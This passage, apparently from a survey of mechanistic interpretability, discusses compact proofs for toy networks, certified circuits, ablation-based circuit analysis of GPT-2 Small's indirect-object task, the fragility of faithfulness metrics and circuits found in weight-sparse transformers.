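Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers each strategy leaves unexplained, which someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one score for each of the 64 answers on each input. The second strategy leaves 2¹⁴ and the third 2¹³. Across all the strategies, proofs that took less computation tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained.

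### Small errors that a proof can't ignore

Some of the proofs replace the head's table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next one, though the ratio varies between networks. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks with a larger ratio. The clearest such trend explained 41% of the variation. This is moderate evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, independently of the length of the proof.

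The main obstacle is what the explanation leaves out. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for 100. In these transformers, the table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table leaves a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately to save computation, the worst-case error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

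### Guarantees for half of the permutation networks

To explain a network trained on S₅, Wu and colleagues give the verifier a label for each neuron, consisting of its representation and ρ-set. The verifier uses these labels to build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. In that network, every pair of shuffles produces the same 120 scores in a different order, so a single run shows how far the correct answer leads for all 14,400 pairs. The verifier then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts a pair as correct only if the lead exceeds this limit. False labels would make the idealised network unlike the real one, which would raise the limit and lower the accuracy the verifier can guarantee.

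The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It would save more time on bigger groups, because its running time grows with the square of the number of group elements, while that of brute force grows with the cube.

Most of the guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%. They averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that fitted the account on inspection and 50.4% for all 100 networks, so the average for the other 45 was close to 0%. Some of those 45 had a higher loss and larger weights than the networks that fitted, possibly because training had settled on a poor solution.

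Wu and colleagues also built a verifier from the coset account. It guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, because the possible deviation from the idealised network was larger than the correct answer's lead. They did not get a useful bound that took less computation than brute force from either of the earlier accounts alone.

Ablation hadn't separated these accounts. A list of important neurons is little help to a verifier, which would still have to run those neurons on all 14,400 pairs. To avoid that, the explanation has to specify what each neuron computes and how the output layer combines the results, so that the verifier can rule out all the wrong answers at once. The 68 edges of the Greater-Than circuit would help just as little as a list of neurons. The verifier could at most skip the computation for the deleted edges, and it would also have to prove that those edges don't make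 the model's answers worse.

A failed bound is harder to interpret. The explanation may be false, or it may be true but leave out something the proof needs. The verifier may also give a weaker bound than the explanation supports, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices that aren't determined by any theorem. The coset account correctly describes a real property of the neurons and still yields a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues therefore regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, and a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against it. Interventions on these networks were better at refuting accounts than at supporting them, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

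### How the middle layer doubles an angle

A compact proof can also show that an explanation leaves one of its nodes unexplained. In the pizza networks, which add modulo 59 by averaging two points on a circle, that node was the MLP. The average lies at an angle of half the sum of the two points' angles, so the network has to double this angle to find the answer. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every pair of numbers to confirm that it does this, so their description of the MLP was in effect a table of its outputs.

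*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron has a preferred direction u. It is active when the average point lies within 90 degrees of u, and most active when the point lies exactly at u. Its output weights favour the answer at the angle 2u.

A network that adds hours on a 12-hour clock, with one neuron for each hour, shows how this works. To compute 2 + 4, the network averages the points for 2 and 4 on the clock face, which gives a point in the direction of 3. Only the neurons for directions 1 to 5 are active. The table gives their effect on the score for 6, ignoring how far the average point is from the centre.

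| Neuron's direction | Activation | Output weight for 6 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

The total for the answer 6 is 1.37. The same calculation gives 1.18 for 7 and −1.37 for 12, so 6 scores highest. The doubling of the angle comes from the relation between each neuron's input and output, added up over neurons that point in all directions, and no single neuron does it alone.

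With more and more neurons, the sum approaches an integral. If the average point has the direction s and the candidate answer has the angle θ, then

∫ ReLU(cos(s − u)) · cos(θ − 2u) du = ⅔ cos(θ − 2s),

where u runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when θ = 2s, which is the correct answer. A real network has a limited number of neurons at slightly uneven angles, so it approximates the integral in the way that a student approximates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle.

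Yip and colleagues studied one network most closely, and its weights fit this account well. In one of its four groups of neurons, doubling the input angle predicted the output angle with an R² above 0.99. The angles were also spread fairly evenly around the circle, which the approximation requires.

Their proof bounds the error of the rectangles without running the MLP on all pairs of inputs. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. The proven upper bound on the error is 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the group, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is so much higher because some rectangles overlap and others leave spaces, and the researchers couldn't bound how these errors partly cancel without using too much computation. A bound below 100% still shows that the account captures something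 real about the MLP. But the proof covers only one component, and its bound is too loose to establish how accurate the whole network is.

The account doesn't fit every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same frequency for its input and output. In those 100, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the groups of neurons, and the median guaranteed upper bound on the error for these groups was 40%.

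Working out the details of the MLP also resolved a puzzle. The main network's scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86, even though the network averages points as a pizza network should. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. Its contribution to the score is proportional to

−cos(θₐ − θ_b) · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ).

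For opposite inputs such as 12 and 6, where the pizza algorithm fails, the first cosine is −1 and the correct answer gets a boost.

### Certificates for circuits

Several papers from 2026 prove properties of circuits without explaining what their parts compute. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's output over a continuous range of inputs, such as all small changes to an image. The method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and uses existing verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs.

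A standard search that tests sample inputs often found circuits that failed this check. Depending on the image dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of its circuits matched the network throughout the range, compared with 100% of the certified circuits. For handwritten digits, certification raised the average circuit size from about 13 to 16 neurons and the search time from under a second to about ten minutes. Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against a range of replacement values for the parts outside it, which addresses the worry that a faithfulness score depends on the choice of ablation.

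An example from their paper shows how little this reveals about the computation. A toy network takes the XOR of six nodes, and the result always equals the input x₂. One node computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, whose XOR is also x₂. The single node and the pair are both perfectly faithful circuits, and the pair stops working if it loses either node. A certificate of agreement with the network would be correct for both, although they compute x₂ differently.

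*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that small changes to the example inputs can change which circuit a search finds. Its method runs the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the parts that nearly always appear. This guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that a limited number of additions, deletions or substitutions among the examples would not change the decision about any certified part. On GPT-2 Small, some certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than uncertified ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee is useful evidence that a circuit isn't an accident of the chosen examples, but it doesn't establish what each part does.

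One of these projects does prove that a circuit matches a stated rule. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) examines how a model chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. In a network the size of GPT-2 Small, a three-edge circuit makes the same choice as a short symbolic program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. However, Somani first had to rebuild the network by removing its normalisation steps, replacing an attention head with a written program and adjusting how the other parts use that program's output. When Somani left the attention heads as trained, a circuit for a similar bracket task was exact only if it kept all 144 heads. The proof therefore establishes what the rebuilt network does, but not how the original chose its quotation marks.

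### Larger networks

People had to find the explanation and write a suitable verifier for the largest-number and permutation proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several layers at once as combinations of features. A general procedure could then turn any crosscoder into a proof about its network.

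On a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories, the method has so far given useful bounds for individual MLP layers but a vacuous one for the whole model. The proof treats each neuron as if a single feature drove it and counts the effects of all other features as error. This error is large in an ordinary crosscoder, where the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of the feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid having several features drive the same neuron raised that share to 60%, with almost no loss in accuracy of description. The bound on the whole model still wasn't useful, and the proof doesn't yet fully cover attention and normalisation.

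The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs will ever scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone would estimate that. ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that unexplained parts behave randomly until someone points out a pattern. For the largest-number networks, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. But an estimate can be wrong in either direction, so it lacks the guarantee that makes a compact proof convincing.

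ARC grades such explanations in bits, by adding the information in the explanation to the surprise that remains once someone has it. Its example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, because each output could have been "false". Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit and makes "true" 75% likely each time, for a total of

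1 + 256 · log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits.

Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because a statement or its negation is always true.

### Short proofs that nobody can follow

None of these measures requires a person to understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest treating the efficiency of a proof as a measure of its simplicity, but a computer can check a proof quickly even if no human can follow it. ARC accepts this consequence. Its 2025 *Competing with sampling* describes explanations in a formal language that could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human". An algorithm would use them to estimate, for instance, how often the network produces a catastrophic output.

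Whether that counts as explaining the network depends on whether a person must be able to follow an explanation, the point of disagreement described earlier. Anyone who requires this needs a second test, because a good bound doesn't guarantee that people can follow the explanation, and the coset account was intelligible but gave no bound. The largest-number, permutation and pizza proofs avoid the problem because people wrote the explanations first. The proofs then checked those explanations, but researchers learned less about the networks from them than one might hope. Gross and colleagues say that theirs led to no qualitatively new insights.

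Although ARC does not require explanations to be readable by humans, it had made little progress in explaining trained networks by the start of 2026. In January, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Despite substantial effort, it had not fully explained one with 432.

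## Ablation studies of circuits in language models

GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, so nobody can list every possible explanation of it or check every input. Researchers studying models this size start with ablations and interchange interventions, then look for other evidence about what the important parts do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and later researchers have examined the circuit they found more closely than any other in a language model.

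### How GPT-2 Small finds the other name

The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple algorithm can do this by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

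To find the heads involved, they used path patching, a kind of interchange intervention that changes a head's influence only along chosen routes. For each sentence, they made another from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then replaced one head's activation with its activation from the three-name sentence, but only along the head's direct route to the output. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head directly supported the right name. Next they looked for heads that influence those heads, working back towards the input. They found 26 attention heads in seven classes.

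Path patching showed that most of these heads matter. The class names are based on additional evidence, which is stronger for some classes than for others.

| Heads | Effect of patching | Proposed job | Evidence for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Logit difference falls | Copy the name they attend to into the output | Average attention of 0.59 to the right name; copy score above 95% |
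| Negative name movers | Logit difference rises | Lower the score of the name they attend to | Copy score of 98% with the sign reversed |
| S-inhibition heads | Falls, through the name movers | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name | Name movers attend more to that name after patching |
| Duplicate token heads | Falls, through the S-inhibition heads | Signal where the repeated name first appeared | Attend to earlier copies of a word in random text |
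| Induction and previous token heads | Falls, through the S-inhibition heads | Send the same signal by another route | Behave as expected on repeated random text |
| Backup name movers | Direct effect appears after removal of the name movers | Replace the name movers | Four of the eight closely resemble name movers |

The copy score comes from the weights and doesn't involve an ablation. Wang and colleagues calculated what a head would write if it attended entirely to one name, and counted how often that name was among the five words the head promoted most. Name movers score above 95% and an average head scores below 20%, which is good evidence that name movers copy names in general.

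The researchers swapped inputs to test whether the earlier heads (the duplicate token and induction heads) pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. Giving these heads activations from sentences with a different position signal reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Activations from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mostly pass on a position. Ablating them would have shown that the signal matters, but would not have identified what it contains.

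Other parts of the account are less complete. Wang and colleagues didn't examine the weights to see how the duplicate token heads detect a repetition, or work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. They also left the MLPs out of their investigation. Removing any single MLP after the first layer's did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task.

If the model finds the right name by rejecting the repeated one, as the proposed algorithm says, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. These results are useful evidence for the algorithm, particularly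 because a flexible alignment map can match an algorithm for the same task even to an untrained model. However, Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these passages, which the original account doesn't cover.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested whether they had found the right set of heads. They removed a head by replacing its activation with the average activation over the three-name sentences. This erases the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information about grammar.

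The faithfulness test removes every head outside the circuit. Removing them lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so it was more faithful by this measure, even though it left out two heads with a large effect on the output.

The completeness test checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when both lose the same heads. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for any set of heads in the circuit. Then

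|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. This test exposes a circuit that contains only one of two sufficient routes, because removing that route disables the circuit but not the model. There are too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that built up K one head at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret most of them. The simpler circuit did worse on the random sets and whole classes, and about equally badly on the sets from the search.

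The minimality test checks whether each head ever makes a difference. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This standard is lenient, and some heads barely met it.

The tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality all assess which components belong to the circuit. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token head" would not change any of the scores.

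### How far the score of one circuit moves

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement values to use
- whether to treat word positions separately
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
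- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then scored the indirect-object circuit under several ablation methods, using its logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) as a percentage of the full model's. The original method, which replaces the outputs of nodes at specific word positions with averages, had given 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. With separate edges for each word position, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the right name's lead was larger in the circuit than in the full model. They find this worrying because that version comes closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Ablating at every word position lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%,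 meaning that the wrong name had the higher logit.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures for the same circuit by averaging the percentages. Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of the scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave differently from the model on many prompts.

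Some of these differences arise because each ablation tests the circuit on a different task. Zeroing the heads outside the circuit also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to compute that too. Replacing those heads' outputs with their averages over three-name sentences keeps this information, so the circuit only has to select the name.

A transformer compiled from a known program shows the same effect. The program calculates what proportion of the symbols so far are x's, and one edge in the transformer supplies only the positions of the symbols. Positions are the same for every input, so the edge matters under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods that resample, but graded them against the edges that matter under zero ablation, and none recovered all of those edges. Miller and colleagues graded edge-based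 versions of the three methods against the edges that matter under resampling, and all three recovered them perfectly. Even when the program is known, researchers must decide what counts as part of the task before they can tell which edges belong in the circuit.

Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that an ablation removes a part's contribution and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, replacing a name mover's activation with one from a sentence about Gary removes evidence for "Mary" and adds evidence for "Gary". To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the part's activation on every input with the single constant that does the least damage. For the median head or MLP on the indirect-object task, this did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Since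 the constant also carries no information about the input, most of the damage in a typical ablation must come from spoofing. The method gives a better estimate of how much the model depends on a part, but it doesn't identify what information the part supplied.

### Causes that single ablations miss

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had found every name mover, they removed all the known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started moving the right name to the output. Some of the eight backup heads they selected had behaved differently before the removal: two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first mention of the repeated name, and another seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may compensate because it was trained with dropout.

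McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this kind of self-repair the Hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same result. But a backup that starts working only after an ablation differs from routes that are always active. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes an example of always-active routes from earlier work on Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer in parallel while the model reasons step by step. Removing one may change little, although the unaltered model uses them all.

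Backup heads are harder to classify, because including them makes a circuit more complete but less true to the model's normal computation. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads move the right name to the output only after the name movers are removed. A circuit without the backup heads therefore stops working when the name movers are removed, while the full model still works.

Ablation can also miss a cause whose effects cancel out before they reach the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, changing part A of a network may change part B, and changing B may change the output, while changing A does not change the output. A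 method that keeps only parts that affect the output will then drop A, even though A is needed to explain B.

Pythia-70M predicts "4" after a list with items numbered 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues (2024) traced this behaviour to a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features. One feature in the circuit promoted the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't explain how the model recognised the sequence. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the final prediction. The new graph ran from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers, then to features for increasing sequences and then to the original feature.

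This tells us more about the algorithm than the first circuit did, because it includes intermediate steps. The names of the steps still depend on Mueller's interpretation of when each feature is active and which words it promotes. Searching for local causes everywhere would make the graph unmanageable. Mueller's search also found features for numbered citations, but these may only reflect the large number of citations in that dataset.

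### The same search on different samples

Researchers usually publish a single circuit from a single dataset. Méloux and colleagues tested how much a circuit would change if they repeated the analysis. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between inputs by about half of its average size. Most searches use faster estimates based on gradients, and one standard estimate often varied by more than its average size.

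They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and repeated the search on each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across the two. The average was 0.561 across three models and three tasks, and about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. On Greater-Than, two searches of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Yet the two circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the model on 20% and 19% of inputs.

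This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat either graph as the model's algorithm. The results for the other two tasks are harder to interpret. The circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct disagreed with the model on about 70% to 80% of inputs, so variation between them may reflect a failed search more than anything about the model. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability alone doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since some of it may come from small samples or poor estimates. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

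*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. Each model read five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and had to output the target. The words came from one of four bands, based on how common they were in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing a circuit's edges left the model with an accuracy of 0% in 69 cases and at most 0.44% in the other six.

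The circuits' edges differed between bands and also between repeated searches for the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Of the edges that appeared in only one condition, just 1% to 2% were stable across repeated searches.

The researchers then started from a core of edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one word-frequency band. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band, depending on the model. This suggests that the added edges were not specialised for rare or common words, since the benefit would then have been mostly confined to one band. In models with more than 70 million weights, the edges that most conditions shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also supported the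 view that the models process all bands in the same way.

A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have detected a difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of parts for the two rules. In those six models, the tests that had produced the negative result correctly found different circuits with different functions.

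These results extend the evidence for multiple explanations from toy networks to language models, but the "interchangeable" circuits can't all replace one another without losing accuracy. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They didn't test for specialisation at particular word positions or among features within a part.

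The study also found a flaw in how researchers often score circuits. If a head has one edge in the circuit, many evaluations leave all of its outgoing edges intact. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, so a published score may come from testing a much larger graph than the one in the diagram.

Different edges are weak evidence that a model runs different algorithms. The most stable edges belonged to the mechanism built around induction heads, 85% to 100% of which was common to all five conditions. The explanation of this mechanism comes from earlier studies of what induction heads do, not from its stability.

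### One faithful circuit for two mechanisms

Searches can also make the opposite mistake and merge several mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed examples of two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. The table shows how faithful the circuits from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were, where 1 matches the full model.

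| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does not show a single algorithm, even though it appears to succeed on both tasks. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28% in both.

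Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences or changing the position of the object to be retrieved from a list. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth.

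The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When only one circuit in a pair works on the other's examples, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their edge scores before searching for circuits, so that each group gets its own graph. They treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right because edge scores are noisy. Testing circuits on each other's examples is more informative than comparing edges, but it doesn't identify the steps two mechanisms share.

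An individual head's function may also vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same name mover head in the indirect-object task carried different internal signals for different sentence templates while keeping its general role. A label such as "name mover" can thus describe a head's general role accurately but omit differences in the signals it carries.

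### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines three strict tests for a good circuit. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often on individual prompts. Independence requires that, after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. Minimality requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges from random paths added to it for comparison.

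| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled programs passed every test, which suggests that the tests work when the true circuit is known. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Still, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model.

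The tests clearly improve on a single percentage because they show which property a circuit lacks. In the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because it only means that the data didn't show a violation. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss real violations. None of the tests examines what the nodes compute.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using an untrained network as a control. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance, using the activations of a language model with random weights. If a method explains an untrained network as well as the trained one, its explanation is not evidence of a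 learned algorithm. Passing this control is necessary, but the paper calls it "a very low bar", since it excludes only explanations that don't depend on training.

The paper also explains why more precise measurement can't always settle where a mechanism is located. The effect of an ablation is definite for a given model, input and replacement value, but the mechanism may have no unique location if several routes can produce the same behaviour.

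Researchers often watch a circuit's score as an experiment runs and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. The researcher first has to state which inputs and interventions the score averages over. On the indirect-object task, the score was the share of the model's normal behaviour that returned when the researcher copied a circuit's activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. For a circuit of 13 heads, 102 samples were enough to establish with 95% confidence that the average score was at least 0.90, while a more conservative method needed 1,875.

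The guarantee applies only to the stated interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it. The two agreed 99% of the time after mild swaps of their internal values, but only 69% after larger ones.

A circuit of only three name movers also passed the 0.90 threshold on the indirect-object task, after 110 samples. Name movers carry the selected name, so copying their activations from the clean run can restore the answer without explaining how the model selected it. Asiaee states that the method doesn't establish whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. The same guarantees would bear more directly on the algorithm if researchers applied them to swaps like those of Wang and colleagues, where a position signal and a name signal predict different results.

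## Circuits pruned from weight-sparse models

A single attention head in GPT-2 Small has about 200,000 weights, so even a perfect list of the heads behind a behaviour doesn't explain most of the computation, which happens inside the heads. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this problem by training new transformers at OpenAI in which nearly every weight is zero. A circuit's nodes can then be single neurons and its edges single weights. Some of these circuits are simple enough to read an algorithm off the diagram. A replication has since shown that an equally clear circuit can still misdescribe the model.

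### Few weights, then few nodes

The models learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. An ordinary, or dense, model can spread a concept over many neurons. In a sparse model, each neuron connects to only a few channels, the numbers that make up the residual stream, so spreading a concept out uses up scarce connections.

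The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every node an adjustable number that decides whether to keep or delete it. Deletion here means mean ablation, with averages taken over the training data. With the model's weights fixed, the search adjusts these numbers to reduce

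task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept),

where λ sets the price of a node. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

### How one model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. After `print("hello`, for example, the model should choose a double mark.

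Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to a string's opening quotation mark. The quote detector is positive for both single and double marks, while the quote type classifier is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The head's query at the last position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the position where the detector is high and copies the classifier's value. The model closes the string with a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

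In idealised form, the algorithm is:

detector(i) = 1 if position i opens a string, otherwise 0  
type(i) = +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark  
answer = type(i) at the position where detector(i) = 1

This is a full articulation, which the Greater-Than diagram didn't provide. Each neuron here only adds up a few weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, so the diagram can show what each neuron computes and still be readable.

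If the account is right, giving the classifier neuron its value from a single-quoted string should make the model switch to a single quotation mark. Doing the same with the detector neuron should change little, because it is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of nodes by hand with interchange interventions, and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted.

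The circuit doesn't cover everything its components do. The two neurons and the attention channels for the key and the value have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning throughout the training data.

### Evidence from deletions and from new inputs

Averaged over the tasks, circuits from a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were sufficient for the tasks, because the model could still perform them when the researchers deleted everything outside a circuit. They were also necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers deleted only the circuit.

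The sufficiency result is weaker evidence than the necessity result, because the search selected each circuit for sufficiency but didn't optimise for necessity. But the necessity result only shows that the intact model needs these nodes for the task, and they could have a different function there than in the pruned circuit.

A second circuit provides better evidence. It determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 20 words and symbols give an average of 0.1, but among 200 they give only 0.01, which may fall below the threshold. The full, unpruned model made this mistake on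 long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment also made the model close a flat list with two brackets. These predictions concern inputs that the search for the circuit never used, so they could easily have been wrong.

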